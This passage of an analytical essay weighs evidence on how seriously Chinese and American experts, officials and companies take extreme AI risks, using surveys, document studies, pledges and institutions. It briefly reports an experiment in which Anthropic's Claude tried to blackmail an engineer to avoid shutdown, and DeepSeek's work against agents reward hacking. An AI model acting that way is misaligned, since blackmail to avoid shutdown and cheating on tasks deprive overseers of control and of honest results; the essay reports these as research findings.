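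There is stronger evidence for an earlier agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It covered only nuclear weapons and had no means of verification, but each government could cite the other's published statement. Bessent's version is potentially much broader, since it could apply to drones, cyberattacks and conventional missiles, but the US government cannot yet point to a Chinese text that contains it.

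In the same interview, Bessent said that the pledge had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These positions are consistent, because rivals can agree that AI should not start a war and still compete to have the better AI. But the pledge concerns how armed forces use AI systems that presumably obey them, so it would do little about a system that had escaped its developers, which is what Hinton and Zeng fear.

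AsiaOne ended its headline with "Bessent says", but a headline a week later dropped the attribution. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), published on 28 November, stated the agreement as a fact, although a longer version of the title added that neither side had explained how it would work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the pledge into a text that both governments publish.

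## Checking the quotations against surveys, document studies and conduct

Most of the people quoted so far chose to speak about extreme risks, and many of the quotations come from collections whose compilers were looking for worried people. The speakers may therefore not be typical of scientists, executives or officials in their countries. They also may not mean what they said. Surveys and systematic studies of documents help show how typical their views are. Sincerity is harder to check, but private conversations and conduct offer some clues.

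### What 1,028 Chinese students thought

In April 2024 two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited respondents through each university's Treehole, an online platform open only to its current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each (at most $2.80). Many of the questions came from American polls, so the results can be roughly compared with those polls.

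| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% yes, 7% no | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2022) |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes, 6% no | 70% yes, 21% no (Rethink Priorities) |
| Should large-scale AI development pause for at least six months? | 35% yes, 43% no | 51% yes, 25% no (Rethink Priorities) |
| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% yes, 33% no | 67% at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
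| Could AI threaten the existence of the human race? | 17% yes, 64% no | 17% very likely, 27% somewhat likely (YouGov) |

Only about one student in six agreed that AI might threaten humanity's existence. If these students resemble other educated young people in China, Zeng Yi speaks for a minority when he warns of extinction. The American public seems more worried, but the comparison is loose because the American polls covered adults of all ages and levels of education, not just students at elite universities, and most were taken about a year earlier. The answers also depend on the wording. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction within the next 10 or 50 years, instead of leaving the date open, they gave lower estimates than YouGov had found.

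Two of the survey's results seem to contradict each other. The students put misaligned AI last when asked what was most likely to cause human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But they gave existential risk the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance, when asked which AI risk concerned them most. A journalist could cite the first result to show that Chinese students dismiss the danger and the second to show that they take it seriously. American adults also ranked AI last among causes of extinction when Rethink Priorities asked them almost the same question, so the low ranking isn't unique to China.

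The students evidently did not all choose the safest answer, since 27% put surveillance first even though it is an awkward subject in China and they had to supply a WeChat account to get paid. Their strong support for regulation is harder to interpret, because nobody knows what share of Chinese respondents would say that the government should regulate anything at all. One of the researchers knew of no Chinese survey with such a baseline and thought the question might be somewhat taboo.

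As with other online surveys, students who visit these platforms and answer questions about AI for a small payment may differ from those who don't. The universities do not publish the ratio of men to women, so the researchers could compare the sample's ratio only with their own estimate. Students' views may also differ from those of scientists and officials. Tsinghua's students said they knew more about AI than Peking University's did, but were less likely to expect it to surpass human intelligence, which is a reason not to assume that people who know more about AI always worry more about it.

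Other polls suggest that optimism about AI is common in China well beyond these two campuses. In Ipsos's 2022 survey, 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a rise of nine percentage points by 2025. The Chinese public did not become more pessimistic overall during those three years, although much more capable models were released.

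### Researchers, mostly without nationalities

Better evidence exists for AI researchers as a whole. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at six leading AI venues what they expected from the technology. It released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the main numbers. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier. The average was about 18%, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

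That result shows that more than a few famous people worry about extreme risks. But Hinton is considerably more worried than the median researcher. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September 2026 he called a 10% chance of AI killing everybody within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". The median researcher also gave 10%, but for a much broader set of outcomes and with no deadline.

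The survey has serious limits of its own. Only about 10% of the people invited replied. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues it drew its list from. Small changes in a question also produced very different answers. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. Nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap.

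Portfolio reports the results for all countries together, which reveals very little about any one country. Suppose a quarter of the respondents worked in China. If none of them had given a probability of 10% or more, 68% of the other respondents would have to have done so to produce the overall figure of 51%. If all of them had, only 35% of the others would have to have done so. The overall figure is compatible with both extremes and everything in between.

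Another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does publish its respondents' regions, but it provides little evidence about experts in Asia. It consulted 272 specialists in AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. Of the 211 who gave a region, 91 worked in North America and 17 in Asia. Even if all 17 had been a random sample of Chinese experts, a result of 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. They were not a random sample, since nearly all the participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years.

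A Center for Long-Term AI poll of Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields found that 76% thought "strong AI" (强人工智能) was achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050. This is evidence about whether they think the technology is possible, but someone can expect strong AI and look forward to it, as Huang Tiejun did in 2015.

### Documents chosen by a rule

Researchers can also sample texts, which avoids the problem of who answers a survey. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) decided in advance which kinds of documents to include. They took national government documents from two existing collections and added white papers and model reports from leading AI companies. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what governments and companies tell audiences at home. The final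 sample had 30 Chinese and 14 American documents.

They read each document line by line in its original language and labelled all 430 passages about a risk or a way of governing AI. Two of them then independently rated how far the two countries' documents agreed on each subject. They rated the overlap "strong" if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

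The overlap was strong on the need for transparency and reliability, weak on privacy, and moderate on dangerous capabilities, which include help with weapons, hacking, mass persuasion and self-replication. Within this last category, Siddiqui and colleagues found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human control, and much more discussion of these abilities in the American documents. Wasil and Durgin selected quotations that acknowledge extreme risks, so their readers could easily have missed this difference.

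The same study shows why counting keywords is risky. Both countries' documents mention dangerous chemicals. In Biden's executive order on AI, the concern was whether AI would help someone build a weapon more than an internet search would. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's research institute, also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classed them under "content security", along with gambling and pornography. An AI that explains how to make a nerve agent would fail both tests, but for different reasons.

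The sampling rule did not make the two sets of documents equivalent. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked, supplied many of them. Almost half of the 241 Chinese passages came from companies, compared with 22 of the American ones. Part of the contrast is therefore between American officials and Chinese businesses. Siddiqui and colleagues settled doubtful cases by discussion and did not calculate how often two readers would give a passage the same label. One of their two sources of government documents was a report on AI safety in China, so the documents taken from it were already a selection.

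The study's main finding about loss of control may also be out of date for official texts. It used documents collected in April 2024, five months before China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first of its three frameworks on AI safety. Repeating the study with current documents from the two executive branches might show the opposite difference.

For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI collected papers with substantial contributions from Chinese authors on the safety of the most advanced models. These papers averaged nearly 15 a month over the latest six months, up from six a month over the previous seven. Concordia AI counted a research group as important only if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three such papers, and 11 groups qualified.

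Papers take months of work, so they are better evidence of interest than a sentence in a speech. But many of these papers are about watermarks, faked videos or users who trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The report also doesn't count American papers or compare the total with all Chinese AI research, which was growing quickly too. It can show that Chinese safety research increased, but not that it caught up with American work or took a larger share of Chinese scientists' attention. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced a 2026 edition of the report in July of that year.

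### Reasons for doubting the speakers

Chinese speakers face constraints that Americans do not. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that prudent people in China won't voice beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that prominent people may repeat a message because they were told to. Some quotations are therefore almost no evidence of what the speaker believes. When a deputy foreign minister tells the UN that AI must remain under human control, he is repeating Xi Jinping's words and would do so whether or not he agreed with them.

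Scientists have more freedom, especially on questions that the leadership has not yet settled, so the date of a warning matters. When Zeng Yi spoke of extinction in July 2023, Xi had not yet published his initiative on AI governance, and Zeng had no official wording to repeat. If a professor first warns of loss of control in late 2026, after Xi and TC260 have both done so, the warning is weaker evidence of his own opinion.

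Prestige is another possible motive. According to the essay on Chinese scientists, it is plausible that some of them discuss AI safety partly to be counted among the world's "farsighted technical visionaries", especially where their interest is recent and the content thin. Huang Tiejun was writing about superhuman machines in 2015, long before this could have earned him invitations abroad. Zhou Bowen took up the subject later, but his laboratory has done substantial work on it. Zheng Nanning's one slide in 2025 was both recent and brief, so prestige is a more plausible motive for him than for the other two, though he may have been sincere.

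Chinese AI leaders also have a diplomatic motive for voicing fears about AI. If American officials believe that China shares their fears, they may be more willing to treat it as a partner and relax controls on chips. Chinese AI leaders who know this can still be sincerely afraid of AI.

American company heads have commercial reasons to talk about safety. At a June 2025 hearing of the House select committee on China, Representative Dusty Johnson asked Jack Clark of Anthropic whether getting safety right might make the United States lose the AI race. According to the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Clark compared AI safety to seat belts and airbags, which had helped carmakers sell more cars, and called it "a way to grow the American existing dominance in the market". He was trying to persuade a committee worried about China and may simply have picked the argument most likely to work.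 Still, his answer does show that safety can be good for business, so supporting it costs a company less than one might think.

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, rejects the commercial explanation. According to International Business Times, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt locked in a race, while many at OpenAI, where he had also worked, had not really taken in the stakes. If he is right, how much trust a warning deserves may depend on which company it comes from.

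### Mahnken's suspicion

Thomas Mahnken's remark about China came just after Clark's comparison with cars. Johnson had asked him whether too much attention to safety could slow the United States down. "Absolutely," Mahnken replied, and said he worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong. He added that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about the risks in the People's Republic of China.

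He was openly guessing and offered no evidence, but he used the guess to argue for speed. That argument is weaker if the Chinese are having the same conversation, and the earlier warnings by Huang, Gao Wen and others show that they were.

Mahnken could more easily have defended a weaker claim, that the public conversation in China involves fewer kinds of people and puts less public pressure on companies. No Chinese legislator had questioned an AI company about loss of control in a televised hearing, as American senators had, and the heads of Chinese AI companies rarely mention that risk.

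Most of the Chinese warnings were in Chinese and nobody promoted them abroad, which is evidence against the view that they are a performance for foreigners. The essay on Chinese scientists argues that even if somebody had planned them as a deception, they would mainly have affected opinion in China. A government that wants people to adopt AI quickly would have little reason to make its own public more worried about it.

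This reply works best for Huang's articles and the 2021 paper. It doesn't apply to Zeng's speech in New York, the joint IDAIS statements, or anything Chinese diplomats say in English. It also doesn't rule out domestic motives, since a scientist who tells Chinese officials that AI is dangerous may also be hoping for a grant for safety research.

### What people say in closed rooms

Private meetings should be more revealing than speeches, since the speakers have no public audience to impress. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. These are "Track 2" talks, in which scholars and former officials take part without representing their governments. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted eight unofficial or semi-official AI dialogues between China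 and Western countries since 2022. Only two of them were mainly about the dangers of the most advanced models.

In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, writes that the unofficial talks have covered loss of control as well as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks. She says she has "personally observed" many experts on both sides sharing similar concerns. Her colleague Sun Chenghao lists loss of control over advanced AI among the technical risks the two countries share.

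Xiao was in the room, so her testimony is useful, but it isn't neutral. She wants the dialogue to continue and argues in the same article that Washington must stop treating China only as a rival. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, leads Xiao's center (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). The organisers also choose whom to invite, and Chinese participants still speak in front of Chinese colleagues, even in a closed room.

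The terminology work is perhaps better evidence than her general impression. Alongside the talks, researchers on the two sides have published three reports on what AI terms mean. The Tsinghua center tried to separate the meanings of 失控 (loss of control), and people seldom do such tedious work for show. An account by an American participant would also help, particularly if that person had expected the Chinese side to be insincere.

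Xiao and Coxon each report what other people said in private. Outsiders can't check these conversations and have only one person's word for each. Coxon's testimony seems a little stronger because he gave up a job at a leading company before he spoke, while Xiao's account supports the work of her own institution.

### Promises that companies made

Public statements commit a company to little, and signing a voluntary pledge commits it to only slightly more. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies from several countries, including the Chinese developer Zhipu (now called Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made commitments of their own, and some of them renewed these in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on extreme risks.

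After that second round, AI Frontiers reported that companies worldwide had an uneven record of keeping the Seoul commitments and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. The later Chinese commitments closely resembled the Seoul ones, so a company that had not kept the first set added little by signing the second.

American companies have also broken promises. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause training. But a company can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still break a promise if keeping it would let a less careful rival get ahead. Broken promises are therefore stronger evidence of what companies will do than of what their leaders believe.

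Delays are more convincing than signatures, because an unreleased model loses commercial value over time. Examples are Anthropic's planned six-week delay and Meta's postponement of Muse. In China, Concordia AI's briefings from September and October 2026 cover a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for hacking. They also describe how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from "reward hacking", meaning scoring well in training without doing the task properly.

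DeepSeek's leaders hardly ever speak about extreme risks, but its engineers are working on the problem of agents that cheat on their tasks. Such cheating is a small example of what worries Bengio, a system pursuing a badly specified goal. The engineers may be working on it simply because customers dislike agents that cheat. Whatever their reason, a study of public statements would miss this work.

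### Tests that companies and laboratories publish

Publishing a test result may embarrass the developer. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Neal Dunn asked Clark about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies do such research and publish it. He said that the same behaviour in Chinese models might go unnoticed, and that "severe risks could come from" there.

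Clark used an embarrassing result to reassure people about his own industry and warn them about its competitors. But the public knew about the blackmail because somebody chose to disclose it, which a company that cared only about appearances would have had good reason not to do.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 Chinese and foreign models for severe risks that summer using Inspect, software written by the British government's AI safety institute. According to AI Frontiers, Clark observed that the Chinese tests were becoming more like British and American ones in both the risks they covered and their methods. The laboratory's work partly addresses his complaint that nobody would know about dangerous behaviour in Chinese models. Chinese companies would address it more fully if they published such tests of their own models before release, as Anthropic does.

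Other work from Zhou Bowen's laboratory has less to do with extreme risks. Several projects in its SafeWork series check AI-written code, reduce factual errors or save computing power. Zhou's broader plan for safe AGI lists "scalable oversight", a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, among its techniques. Nobody can do this yet, so the plan presents a research goal as an existing tool. This is a reason to doubt that the plan is well developed, but not to doubt that Zhou is worried.

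Test results can also show where developers' efforts have succeeded. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that in the first quarter's results from its own testing platform, safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety stagnates". This pattern fits the priorities of CAICT, which rated loss of control as a "medium-low" risk. But teaching a model to refuse a question about explosives may just be easier than making sure it never deceives anyone, so the results don't prove that developers neglected loss of control.

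### An institute without staff

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, debuted in Paris in February 2025 during an international AI summit. In Chinese it is called a "network", which is a better description because it brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi.

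Its founding document goes further than most official Chinese texts by calling for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". India and France had announced their own institutes a month earlier, and neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

CnAISDA had very few resources to act on those words. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers. It did not test models itself, though some of its members did. Singer and colleagues, who also wrote the AI Frontiers article, interviewed dozens of people and read hundreds of Chinese documents, and concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. They think the government supported it largely to gain a place in international discussions.

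The association's lack of a Chinese website is a small sign that it was speaking mainly to foreigners, which is what sceptics suspect of Chinese AI safety in general. Yet Yao and Zeng had warned of extreme risks long before the association existed. They could have been sincere while the officials who backed them were mostly interested in diplomacy. Singer and colleagues give a similar account, in which experts who seem genuinely worried obtained an institution by using the government's wish to take part in international talks.

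The network also let the government avoid choosing between groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had been competing to become the national institute. Several websites already claimed to represent one. Because the network included all the groups, the government did not have to give any of them the authority to test models or delay a release. That may be good politics, but a government that saw preventing a catastrophe as urgent would probably have put someone in charge.

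The American institute is almost the reverse case. It lost "safety" from its name but kept the job of testing advanced models. In 2025, at least, it had more capacity than the Chinese body to find a dangerous model, although someone who compared only their names and founding documents would conclude that China was doing more about catastrophic risks.

### What one sentence by Andrew Yao can prove

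In July 2024, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. Singer and colleagues quote him as saying, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." This is one of the strongest warnings from a senior Chinese scientist, but it is easy to read too much into it.

In that sentence, Yao was predicting what would happen if nobody acted, not that humanity would die out. He also said the destruction could come from the nature of the computer or from malicious people, so he was warning of misuse as well as loss of control.

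To judge what the sentence proves, it helps to ask how much more likely Yao would have been to say it if a given claim were true than if it were false. Statisticians call this ratio the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is

odds after hearing the quotation = odds before × likelihood ratio

A reader who starts with even odds that Yao is seriously worried, and thinks a worried Yao would be four times as likely to say this as an unworried one, would end with odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The four is only illustrative, but a ratio well above one seems reasonable. Yao already had a Turing Award and a public letter of praise from Xi, so he had little need for any prestige the subject could bring him. He did have some institutional interest, since Chinese experts were then hoping for a national safety institute and he became one of the leading figures in CnAISDA.

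His other statements raise the probability further. He is one of the main organisers of IDAIS, and a year after the Shanghai speech he called for attention to "existential risks" from AI, according to MIRI. But these statements are not independent. Once a scientist is known for a warning, repeating it is easier than withdrawing it, so the fifth repetition should count for much less than the first.

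Andrew Yao's speech is almost no evidence that most Chinese AI experts agree with him. The conference needed only one speaker with his views, so he was about as likely to give the same speech if 10% of his colleagues shared his fears as if 60% did. Finding out how many do would take a survey of Chinese researchers with a decent response rate.

The speech provides a little more evidence about state policy. Senior officials attend this conference, and Yao probably would not have spoken so bluntly there if the Party had decided that such fears were nonsense. The quotation is therefore decent evidence that the leadership tolerated the warning, but poor evidence that they agreed with it. Later that month, the Party's Third Plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety, but the official explanation of that decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An official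 from Jiangsu Province came closer to Yao's concerns when he called in *People's Daily* for research on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

Yao's sentence is an even weaker forecast of action, because he does not decide what Chinese companies may train or release. In the following year, the state backed an association that did not test models, and companies signed commitments that nobody enforced. The government's priorities in July 2024, which put growth first, would have predicted this better than Yao's statement. The mandatory standard on AI agents that China began drafting in 2026 is a better guide to what companies will have to do next. Its final text will show whether they must prevent agents from escaping human control or only from making ordinary errors, such as deleting the wrong files.
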